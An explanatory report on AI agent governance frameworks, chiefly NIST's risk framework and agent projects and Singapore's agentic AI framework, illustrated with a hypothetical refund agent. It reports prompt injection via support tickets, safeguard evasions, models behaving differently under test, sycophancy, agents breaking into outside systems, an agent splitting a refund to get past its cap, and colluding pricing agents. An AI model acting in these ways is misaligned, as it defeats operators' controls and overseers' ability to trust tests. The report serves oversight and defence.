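# Frameworks and standards for responsible AI agent development, and how far organisations follow them

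## What AI agents are, and what frameworks, standards and laws ask of their builders

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. For example, an agent can find a shop order and refund it, rather than just explain the returns policy as a chatbot would. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published many sets of rules for building agents responsibly. Under most of them, builders should work out what could go wrong, test for it, restrict what the agent can do, record the results and monitor the agent after release. The rules differ in who writes them, who checks compliance, and what happens to organisations that don't comply.

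Agentic AI has no consensus definition, according to *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidelines, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. NIST uses "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "agentic AI" in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over long periods. A rule about "agentic AI" could therefore cover a single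 customer-service agent under NIST's definition but not under the OECD's.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four properties to decide which products to count, rather than choosing among the definitions. A system had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside itself, and cope with loosely worded instructions.

### Model, scaffolding, tools and permissions

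The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model by itself keeps no memory between calls and cannot act. The scaffolding, which many researchers call a harness, turns the model into an agent by running a loop. It sends the model the goal, the instructions, a list of tools and the record so far. The model replies with plain text or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the scaffolding runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or time runs out.

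A tool is a named function with inputs, such as one that takes an order number and returns the order. Permissions determine which tool requests succeed. A developer can write "never refund more than $100" into the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply, or can program the refund tool to reject larger amounts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of permission systems, finds that fixed rules in code give firmer guarantees than AI-based guardrails. Its classification also includes systems with no known enforcement beyond the agent's best efforts. Even when permissions are well enforced, an agent can take a permitted action that nobody wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked it to do.

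Several organisations usually share the work. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer uses it in its own organisation or for its customers.

### An example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop deploys a customer-service agent that a software company has built on another company's model. The agent has four tools. One fetches customers' messages, one looks up accounts and orders, one sends replies and one issues refunds. The shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, requires the customer's explicit confirmation, and requires any refund above $100 to go to a member of staff.

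Agents of this sort have been a standard test case since *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a database, a policy and a set of tools, and had a language model play the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) lists the failures that such work reveals: wrong information, breaches of policy, unfinished transactions and misread requests.

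Other failures are harder to foresee. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task with two similar-looking customer accounts, where a mix-up would send one person's money to another. In a second task, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue one. In a third, the support ticket contains a misleading comment from the customer, saying that someone at the company has promised a full refund. This resembles prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. Sometimes the deployer is at fault. In one task, its instructions forbid the agent to tell customers that the shop has denied a refund, and require it to say that the request is with the finance department, although nobody has sent it there.

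A $100 cap in the refund tool would block any larger refund, but it would not stop an agent from promising a customer $400 or sending a $90 refund to the wrong account.

### Why a test of the model does not test the agent

The same model can perform very differently with different scaffolding. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores on a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with standard scaffolding, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with scaffolding that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

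Putting a model inside an agent can change its safety behaviour too. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave four models 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five scientific agents. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the plain requests alone and 72% inside one of the agents. GPT-6 Luna complied with plain requests no more often inside any of the five, but under an attack that adapts to the model's replies, its compliance rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% inside agents. Some combinations of model and agent were safer than the model alone. The study covers one field and used another model as judge, so its percentages will not carry over to refunds, but it shows that nobody can infer an agent's behaviour from the model's. Lee and colleagues advise developers to repeat safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools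 or orchestration change.

A model's refusal in chat is also weak evidence that it will refuse to act. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five older open models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. The requests given with tools named specific ones, and this difference in wording may account for part of the gap. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira found the same divergence between refusals and actions in six frontier models, even when their instructions stressed safety.

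Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, trace such gaps to four differences between answering a test question and acting as an agent. An agent receives long, messy input instead of a short summary. It can do far more than pick an answer, it reacts to the results of its earlier actions, and its scaffolding changes how the model plans and remembers. For example, asking a model whether a shop should refund an order without proof of purchase does not test whether it can find that proof in a thread of thirty messages.

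Builders also need to test the whole agent more than once. Wiedmann and colleagues ran coding agents on four scientific tasks, five times per configuration. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished some runs but not others, and they conclude that a reliable comparison takes about five runs. Averages can hide this kind of variation. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared two sets of scaffolding around the same Qwen model on 570 cases. The outcomes differed on 134 cases, but 75 of these succeeded only with one set and 59 only with the other, so the overall success rates were nearly the same.

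### Kinds of test

A task evaluation scores an agent on set tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the transcript, the full record of reasoning and tool calls, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For a refund, the outcome is the entry in the payment system, whatever the agent told the customer. Yao and colleagues scored agents by comparing the database at the end of each conversation with the correct end state. This method can pass an agent that broke the rules. *CXBench* (2026) scores procedure separately, because an agent can process a return correctly without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

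Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then pass^k = *p*^k. A refund agent that handles a task correctly 90% of the time would then succeed in all of eight attempts only about 43% of the time. Testers of harmful behaviour often record a failure if any of several attempts produces a harmful answer, as Lee and colleagues did with three attempts at a plain request.

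Red-teaming is testing in which people or machines deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Red-teamers of the refund agent would plant false approvals in tickets, impersonate other customers and split one large claim into several small ones. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), stresses that red-teaming results set only a lower limit on how badly a system can behave. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. It also warns that some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

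Monitoring after release catches some of what these tests miss. The Singapore AI Safety Institute gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which in April 2025 affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users after the company's evaluations had missed its excessive flattery. A shop could monitor the number of refunds per hour, the share that staff later reverse, and the requests that the refund tool rejects. Monitoring helps most when someone can still undo the action, and NIST asked companies how much progress they had made on such rollbacks.

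### Kinds of document

Each test leaves a record, and these records have different names and readers under the rules. A risk assessment, ideally done before release, describes the possible harms, their severity and likelihood, and what the organisation will do about them. A technical file is a detailed, usually unpublished account of design, tests and controls that a developer keeps for regulators or auditors. A model card is a short public description of a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A system card is a developer's published report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or agent. Logs record what the agent did, call by call. An incident report describes a particular failure, its cause and the response, and public databases collect some of these reports.

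Documents about a model have the same limits as tests of it. The model card for the refund agent's underlying model would not mention the $100 cap or the look-alike accounts, because the model's developer doesn't know about either. NIST therefore asked what documentation model developers should give the companies that build agents, and which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluation reports include the system version, the environment, the task, the success criteria and the assumptions that link the result to a real risk. Without the version and the environment, a reader cannot tell whether the agent tested is the one now issuing refunds.

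### Four kinds of rule

In this report, a framework is a published set of practices for managing risk, usually voluntary and without a pass mark. A standard sets defined requirements for a product or process. The organisation itself or an outsider can check whether those requirements are met, which is called a conformity assessment. The report also covers company policies and laws.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
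|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Government agencies, international bodies, industry groups | Usually only the organisation itself | No legal penalty under the framework |
| Certifiable standard | Standards bodies or private groups | An outside auditor, if the organisation seeks a certificate | The auditor withholds or withdraws the certificate |
| Company policy | The company | Its own staff, sometimes outsiders whom it invites | Whatever the company decides, plus public criticism |
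| Binding law | Legislatures and regulators | Regulators and courts, sometimes independent assessors | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a product, lawsuits |

Singapore's framework for agents and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are voluntary. Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how they manage AI. The European Union's AI Act is law. A voluntary framework can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract, and a legislature can require a company to publish its own policy and follow it.

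### Five claims about compliance

When a company says it "follows" one of these rules, it may mean that it adopted the framework, that it carried out the steps, that it disclosed doing so, that an outsider checked this, or that harm fell as a result. None of these implies the next, so each needs its own evidence.

Adoption is the easiest to show. A signed commitment or a dated internal policy is enough if it names the framework and the products it covers. Adopting a framework takes little effort, and a shop could do it without changing its refund agent.

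An organisation needs working records to show that it carried out the steps, such as test results from before the release date, the name of the person who approved the launch, and logs showing that the refund tool rejected a $400 request. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) observes that an organisation can comply on paper while its control of an agent remains weak. He proposes a scoring method, implemented in his own company's software, that does not count a requirement as met when the evidence is missing.

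A company can disclose a practice simply by publishing a description of it, and outsiders often have nothing else to go on. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. Their index marks a field "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that there was nothing to report. A company that publishes no test results may have run no tests, or may have run them without publishing the results. A published description of a procedure also does not prove that anyone followed it.

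The evidence for an outside check is the outsider's report, or at least its scope. Readers need to know who did the work, who paid for it, which version the assessors examined, how much access they had and whether they were free to publish. An audit of the shop's management procedures could be thorough without including a test refund.

Harm reduction is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison. The shop would have to count wrongful refunds and leaked customer details before and after a change, or with and without a control, and check that staff had not become better or worse at reporting them. The result also depends on what the shop counts. In *Mind the GAP*, controls that operated while the agent was running reduced information leakage in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden actions, so counting only attempts would have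 missed the reduction in leakage. That result comes from test cases, and showing a fall in real harm would require records from agents in use.

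## NIST's voluntary risk framework and its work on agents

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. Congress called for such a guide in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector, whether they build AI or only use it. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

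The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It also names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system works accurately and consistently, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and faults, protects privacy, and keeps harmful bias in check. People can get information about it and hold someone responsible for what it does, and they can understand how and why it reached a result. These aims can conflict. For example, full logs of a refund agent's conversations make it easier to find out who was responsible for a bad refund, but they also store more of customers' personal details.

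### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The practical part of the framework consists of four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes an outcome, such as having an inventory of AI systems, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, but NIST does not expect anyone to carry out all of them.

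Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system. It produces policies more than test results. Under Govern, the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, records who is responsible for decisions about risk, trains its staff, schedules reviews and plans how to retire systems safely. It also sets policies for suppliers' software and data, with a fallback in case a supplier's high-risk component fails. For the online shop in the earlier example, this could mean listing the refund agent in a register, making a named executive answerable for it, and planning for when the supplier withdraws the underlying model.

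Under Map, staff work out what a system is for and what could go wrong. They write down its intended purpose, its expected users, the laws that apply, the limits of its knowledge and how people will oversee it. They look for risks in every component, including third-party components, and estimate the likelihood and size of each impact. They also record what to consider when testing the system. The organisation should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. The shop might decide at this point that its agent can look up orders but not issue refunds.

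The Measure function covers most of the testing. The organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and records any risk that it can't or won't measure. It tests the system in conditions similar to actual use and documents the test sets, metrics and tools. Separate subcategories cover safety, security, privacy, bias, explainability and environmental impact. For safety, the organisation should show that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance and that the system can fail safely, especially when operating beyond its knowledge limits. Independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system, should take part in regular assessments. Once the system is in use, the organisation monitors its behaviour and gives users a way to report problems and appeal against the system's decisions.

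For the refund agent, realistic conditions would mean testing the whole agent with its tools and the shop's policy. NIST doesn't specify how many runs are enough or what success rate an agent needs, so one shop could run each task once and record a 90% success rate, while another could run each task eight times and count only the tasks that succeeded every time. Both would have measured performance and documented the result.

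In the Manage function, the organisation acts on these results. It decides whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead, and ranks the risks. It can reduce a serious risk, transfer it (for example, through insurance), avoid it or accept it. It documents the risks that remain for buyers and users. It also needs a way to override or switch off a system that is not behaving as intended, and someone responsible for doing so. After release, it keeps records of monitoring, changes and incidents, and tells the people affected when something has gone wrong. A shop that accepts the risk of an occasional $90 refund to the wrong account would have to record that decision and know who can suspend the agent outside working hours.

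### Why there is no pass mark

NIST does not define an acceptable level of risk, so an organisation cannot pass or fail the framework. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, within any limits set by law or its industry. A numerical threshold would also have meant little in 2023, when NIST noted that the field had no consensus on robust and verifiable methods for measuring AI risk and trustworthiness.

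NIST comes closest to setting a firm limit in its advice on unacceptable risks. If severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, it advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk. Each organisation still judges whether its own risks are unacceptable.

An organisation can make the framework more concrete by writing a profile, which describes how it meets the outcomes now (a current profile) or how it intends to meet them (a target profile). Comparing the two shows the gaps. The shop could put "no more than one wrongful refund in 10,000" in its target profile, and an outsider could then check the agent against that figure. But the shop would choose the figure itself, and a competitor could choose one a hundred times looser.

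### A new name and a draft second version

Since autumn 2026, NIST has used "super intelligence", or SI, for what it previously called AI. President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The White House argued that the older term no longer described what the technology could do. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order applies to executive agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

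The order uses US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence to define SI, so the new name covers the same systems as the old one. An "SI agent" in a NIST document could therefore be a shop's refund agent. This can mislead readers, because the technology industry typically uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey says existing legal definitions stay as they are for now, but expects the new terms to create difficulties for companies' governance programmes. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". NIST had already retitled its main AI page,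 which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence* by 30 September.

NIST is also renaming the risk framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 and invited public comment. The White House had told the agency in July 2025 to revise version 1.0 and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### NIST's projects on agents

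Version 1.0 of the framework has no subcategories on tool permissions, agent identity or prompt injection. NIST addresses these subjects in separate projects, several of which are still consultations or drafts.

NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security was a consultation and set no requirements. NIST was concerned about attacks through material that an agent reads, models that someone has tampered with, and agents that pursue the wrong objective even when nobody is attacking them. It asked companies what threats they saw, which defences worked, how they assessed an agent's security, and how they limited and monitored the environment it ran in.

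In February 2026, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme of work that sets no requirements for developers. NIST uses it to support industry-led standards for agents, encourage open protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and research agent security and identity.

The work on identity and authorisation addresses situations such as the refund agent calling the payment system, which has to verify which agent is calling, on whose behalf, and what that person has allowed it to do. If the agent uses an employee's login, the payment system will record that the employee issued the refund. The agent will also have all the employee's permissions, including any it doesn't need. Giving the agent its own identity, with limited permissions that someone can revoke, would solve both problems.

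NIST began its work on agent identity with a concept paper in February 2026, in which it asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in a series on NIST's cybersecurity blog, discussed how to design systems for managing agent identities. Neither the concept paper nor the blog post is finished guidance.

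Work on a common vocabulary for attacks is further along. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to limit them, which focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. Comments close on 18 December 2026. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This could help red teams describe what they tried in terms other teams would understand, but the taxonomy does not specify how much testing is enough.

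NIST has also finished a report on its May 2026 workshop about incidents, which had more than 400 participants. The report records what participants said and does not recommend practices. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, lists areas for future work, including updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying how model developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. That division matters to the shop because, if its agent starts sending refunds to the wrong people, the shop has the payment records, the software company has the scaffolding, and only the model's developer can examine the model.

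The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, has issued guidance with partner agencies on adopting agentic AI services. The guidance is for organisations, such as the shop, that bring agents into their own operations.

### Ten practices for incidents in training and evaluation

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), finished but voluntary guidance on agents that escape their developers' control. Three months earlier, agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into another company's systems. The guidance is version 1.0, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change its details.

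The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that it is especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Evaluators sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so an agent may be most dangerous before any customer has used it.

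The document defines a **control incident** as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, where these set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. The rules can be explicit or implicit, and an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. The document defines a **near-miss** as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

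"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. Suppose the refund agent meets its $100 cap and splits a $400 refund into four payments without being told to. This would be a control incident if the shop considered it significant, and the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If a monitor stopped the agent just before the first payment, it would probably be a near-miss. If the agent split the refund because a customer had hidden an instruction in a support ticket, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The shop would lose the same $400 whether or not the split was instructed, and would need a record of everything the agent had read to determine which had happened.

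The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network without authorisation.

The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and put in place technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
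| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The first practice includes technical controls on the assumption that instructions alone will not contain an agent. Developers should tell the agent the scope of its task and any restrictions, but they should also give it access only to the systems, information and tools it needs. Where possible, they should restrict its network access to an approved list and route its connections through a monitored gateway. They should limit communication between agents to intended channels, and pay particular attention to any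 route by which an agent could copy a model or run one unobserved. The agencies advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, and an agent may quickly find weaknesses that human staff have overlooked for years.

Organisations should also write a policy for responding to particular scenarios, build tools to enforce it automatically, and be able to stop an agent quickly. Before relying on these controls, they should have both people and AI systems red-team them. The agencies would allow AI red-teamers only where acting outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, because an AI tester could itself cause an incident.

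The second practice concerns people and procedures. The organisation sets criteria for recognising incidents and near-misses and scoring their severity. It runs drills, gives outsiders a way to report problems, and works with independent auditors and evaluators. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now two developers could score the same event differently. That would make it hard to compare their records or tell whether serious incidents are becoming more common.

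The later stages depend heavily on this preparation. An organisation can't analyse evidence it never collected, and an agent that can interfere with its monitor could make the evidence misleading. To recover, the organisation should verify and strengthen its containment before the agents resume work, rather than simply restart them.

In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the reporting stage, arguing that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company whose systems have been damaged cannot use it to force a developer to hand over evidence, or even to respond. Notifying the government is also voluntary, unless another rule requires it.

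### What is known about uptake

Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations that follow the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST does not certify organisations that use it, and they can adopt it without telling anyone. The 240 contributors helped to develop the framework but do not necessarily use it. An adoption percentage is worth repeating only if readers can trace it to a survey and see who answered and what they were asked. Even then, it would not measure how thoroughly organisations had carried out the framework's four functions.

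Companies have legal reasons to adopt the framework. When version 1.0 came out, the law firm Akin Gump advised in *New AI Guidance NIST Reveals First Version of AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody was legally required to implement it, but that it would likely be used to judge whether a company's AI technology was reasonable. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, lets a company avoid liability for a violation it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST's guidance has no pass mark, so a court may have to decide what counts as substantial compliance.

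Even an accurate count of adopters would not show whether the framework reduces harm. NIST wrote in 2023 that it would work with others in the field to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure whether AI systems had become more trustworthy.

### Can anyone audit a voluntary outcome?

The main objection to the framework is that it gives an auditor little to check an organisation against. An auditor can confirm that the organisation has a register, a risk assessment and a set of test results, but will find it much harder to judge whether the tests were good enough, because NIST has not set a standard for them. For example, the safety outcome under Measure compares the remaining risk with a tolerance that the organisation chose, so a careless organisation can meet it by tolerating more risk.

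NIST argues that the framework must be flexible to work for organisations of all sizes, in every sector and for any use of AI. The threshold for acceptable risk shouldn't be the same for a wrongful refund as for a wrong dose of medicine, and a company with five employees cannot run a bank's testing programme. Fixed requirements also go out of date. Detailed tests written in January 2023 would probably have focused on what models write and missed much of what agents can now do.

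These are good reasons for NIST not to set one threshold for everyone, but they do not explain why an organisation should be able to leave its own thresholds unstated. A company could write down its thresholds before testing and let an outsider check the results against them, while keeping the flexibility it needs. The framework allows this through profiles but does not require it.

Regulators can also check how individual companies in their sectors use AI, which NIST cannot do because it doesn't supervise companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including agents. The framework covers testing, documentation and internal audit, and illustrates how to sort systems into tiers by risk.

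The October practices would be easier to audit than the 2023 framework, although they are just as voluntary. An outside auditor could check whether an agent's network traffic passes through a monitored gateway, ask for the record of the last drill, or order a shutdown and time it. Phrases such as "where possible" still let the developer decide that a control doesn't apply, though an auditor could ask why.

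## Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI

Singapore has a voluntary governance framework specifically for AI agents. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry (MDDI) called it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses on deploying agents responsibly, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates Singapore's technology and media industries, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. IMDA released version 1.5, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 20 May, taking account of feedback from more than 60 companies.

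According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations do not have to comply with the framework but remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The online shop in the earlier example could therefore be liable if its agent refunded the wrong customer.

Under the framework's four parts, organisations should limit the risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. IMDA expects them to return to the earlier parts when monitoring turns up something unexpected.

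### Limiting the risks in advance

Like NIST, IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, but it lists factors specific to agents. The impact depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can read sensitive data or reach outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood of failure rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to untrusted material. Version 1.5 adds the complexity of the whole system and reliance on an agent that another company supplies or runs. Some tasks don't need an agent, because ordinary software with fixed steps would do them better.

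IMDA distinguishes an agent's **action-space**, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its **autonomy**, the degree to which it decides how to reach its goal. An organisation could shrink the refund agent's action-space by taking away its refund tool, or reduce its autonomy by making it follow a fixed procedure.

Under the framework, each agent should have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent accountable for it. A central register should list every agent and its permissions, partly to prevent "agent sprawl", where an organisation loses track of the agents it has created. Permissions should cover only what the task needs and should expire. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle some cases badly, such as an agent that acts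 for several people with different permissions or creates further agents.

Some risk will remain, and the organisation has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. IMDA does not set a threshold for acceptable risk, so the objection to NIST's framework also applies to IMDA's.

### Keeping people accountable

IMDA suggests that an organisation's leaders decide what agents may be used for, its product teams build, test and monitor them, and its security teams set minimum protections and carry out red-teaming. Contracts with outside suppliers should set out who is responsible for what. If a supplier cannot provide basic controls, such as a log of the agent's tool calls, the organisation should look for an alternative or give the agent less to do.

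People should approve an agent's most consequential actions, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions (IMDA counts payments and outgoing messages among them) and behaviour that is unusual for that agent. An approval request should be short and make the risk clear, rather than give the reviewer a raw log. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

Approval works only if reviewers pay attention. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right. Version 1.5 recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections or very fast decisions may mean staff are approving everything.

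These figures are ambiguous, because reviewers of an excellent agent would also reject very little. The shop could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a refund request it knows is wrong and counting how many of them catch it. IMDA also cautions that an agent's stated reasoning may not accurately explain its actions, so a reviewer needs to see the order itself as well as the agent's reasons for refunding it.

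### Why limits belong in the system

Version 1.5 adds advice on choosing between controls. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers rules enforced by the surrounding software over instructions in the model's prompt. An agent cannot call a tool that the software blocks, but it may misread or lose track of an instruction, or an attacker may persuade it to ignore one. An organisation can also apply the same software rule everywhere, whereas prompts vary between users. Likewise, if an agent must look up an order before refunding it, building that sequence into the workflow is more reliable than instructing the agent to follow it.

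Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company in one of the framework's case studies, takes this approach unusually far. It uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it does not allow. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so a malicious prompt cannot extract them from it.

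Fixed rules work only for risks that someone can define precisely. A program can easily check whether a refund exceeds $100, but it can't so easily check whether a reply amounts to a promise of money. IMDA accepts that safeguards based on AI models may work best for risks like harmful content, which takes many forms. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding more monitoring or human review.

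Several agents working together need further controls. Version 1.5 describes agents that interpret a user's request differently and work towards different goals, and pricing agents at rival companies that converge on high prices without any instruction to collude. In another example, close to the shop's business, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent could pass its own tests, and the company would still break its promise to the customer. IMDA recommends limiting the memory that agents share and having them exchange structured messages rather than free text, which makes it harder for a stray instruction to spread between them.

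### Testing before release

IMDA recommends testing for four things that matter more for agents than for chatbots:

- **Whole-task accuracy:** whether the agent completes the task correctly.
- **Adherence to policy:** whether it follows the organisation's procedures and asks for human approval when it should.
- **Tool use:** whether it calls the right tools, in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions.
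- **Robustness:** how it copes with errors and unusual cases.

Testers should examine the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final output. When agents work together, testers should test them both separately and as a group, including how the others behave after an attacker takes over one. The test environment should resemble the real one as closely as possible without letting an unproven agent affect the outside world.

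Because agents don't always behave the same way twice, IMDA advises running each test several times and making small changes to the wording. It also recommends using enough test cases, under varied conditions, to reveal rare but serious failures. This produces long records that are hard to grade. IMDA suggests checking structured tool calls with code, having people or AI models assess the reasoning, and also judging the run as a whole.

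The framework does not specify how many runs are enough. The two calculations below use invented figures to illustrate why the number matters.

Suppose a refund takes ten independent steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It would then complete about 60% of refunds correctly (0.95^10). To complete 95% correctly, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent. A mistake in finding the account can make every later step wrong, although an agent sometimes notices an error and corrects it. The calculation therefore can't predict a real agent's success rate, but it does show that an agent can score well on each step and still often fail the whole task.

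**Illustration 2: 300 runs without a failure.** Suppose the shop runs its agent 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. At 2,000 requests a week, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 20 failures a week. In general, *n* clean runs support a limit of about 3/*n*, so the shop would need about 3,000 clean runs to support a limit of 0.1%. The runs must also be independent and resemble real requests. Sixty scenarios repeated five times make 300 runs, but they are much weaker evidence about situations outside those sixty.

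### The October 2026 testing guide

On 14 October 2026, IMDA published a separate guide to testing agents, the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*. It extends IMDA's earlier guide for applications such as chatbots, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which discusses how much testing different uses need and what scores are good enough.

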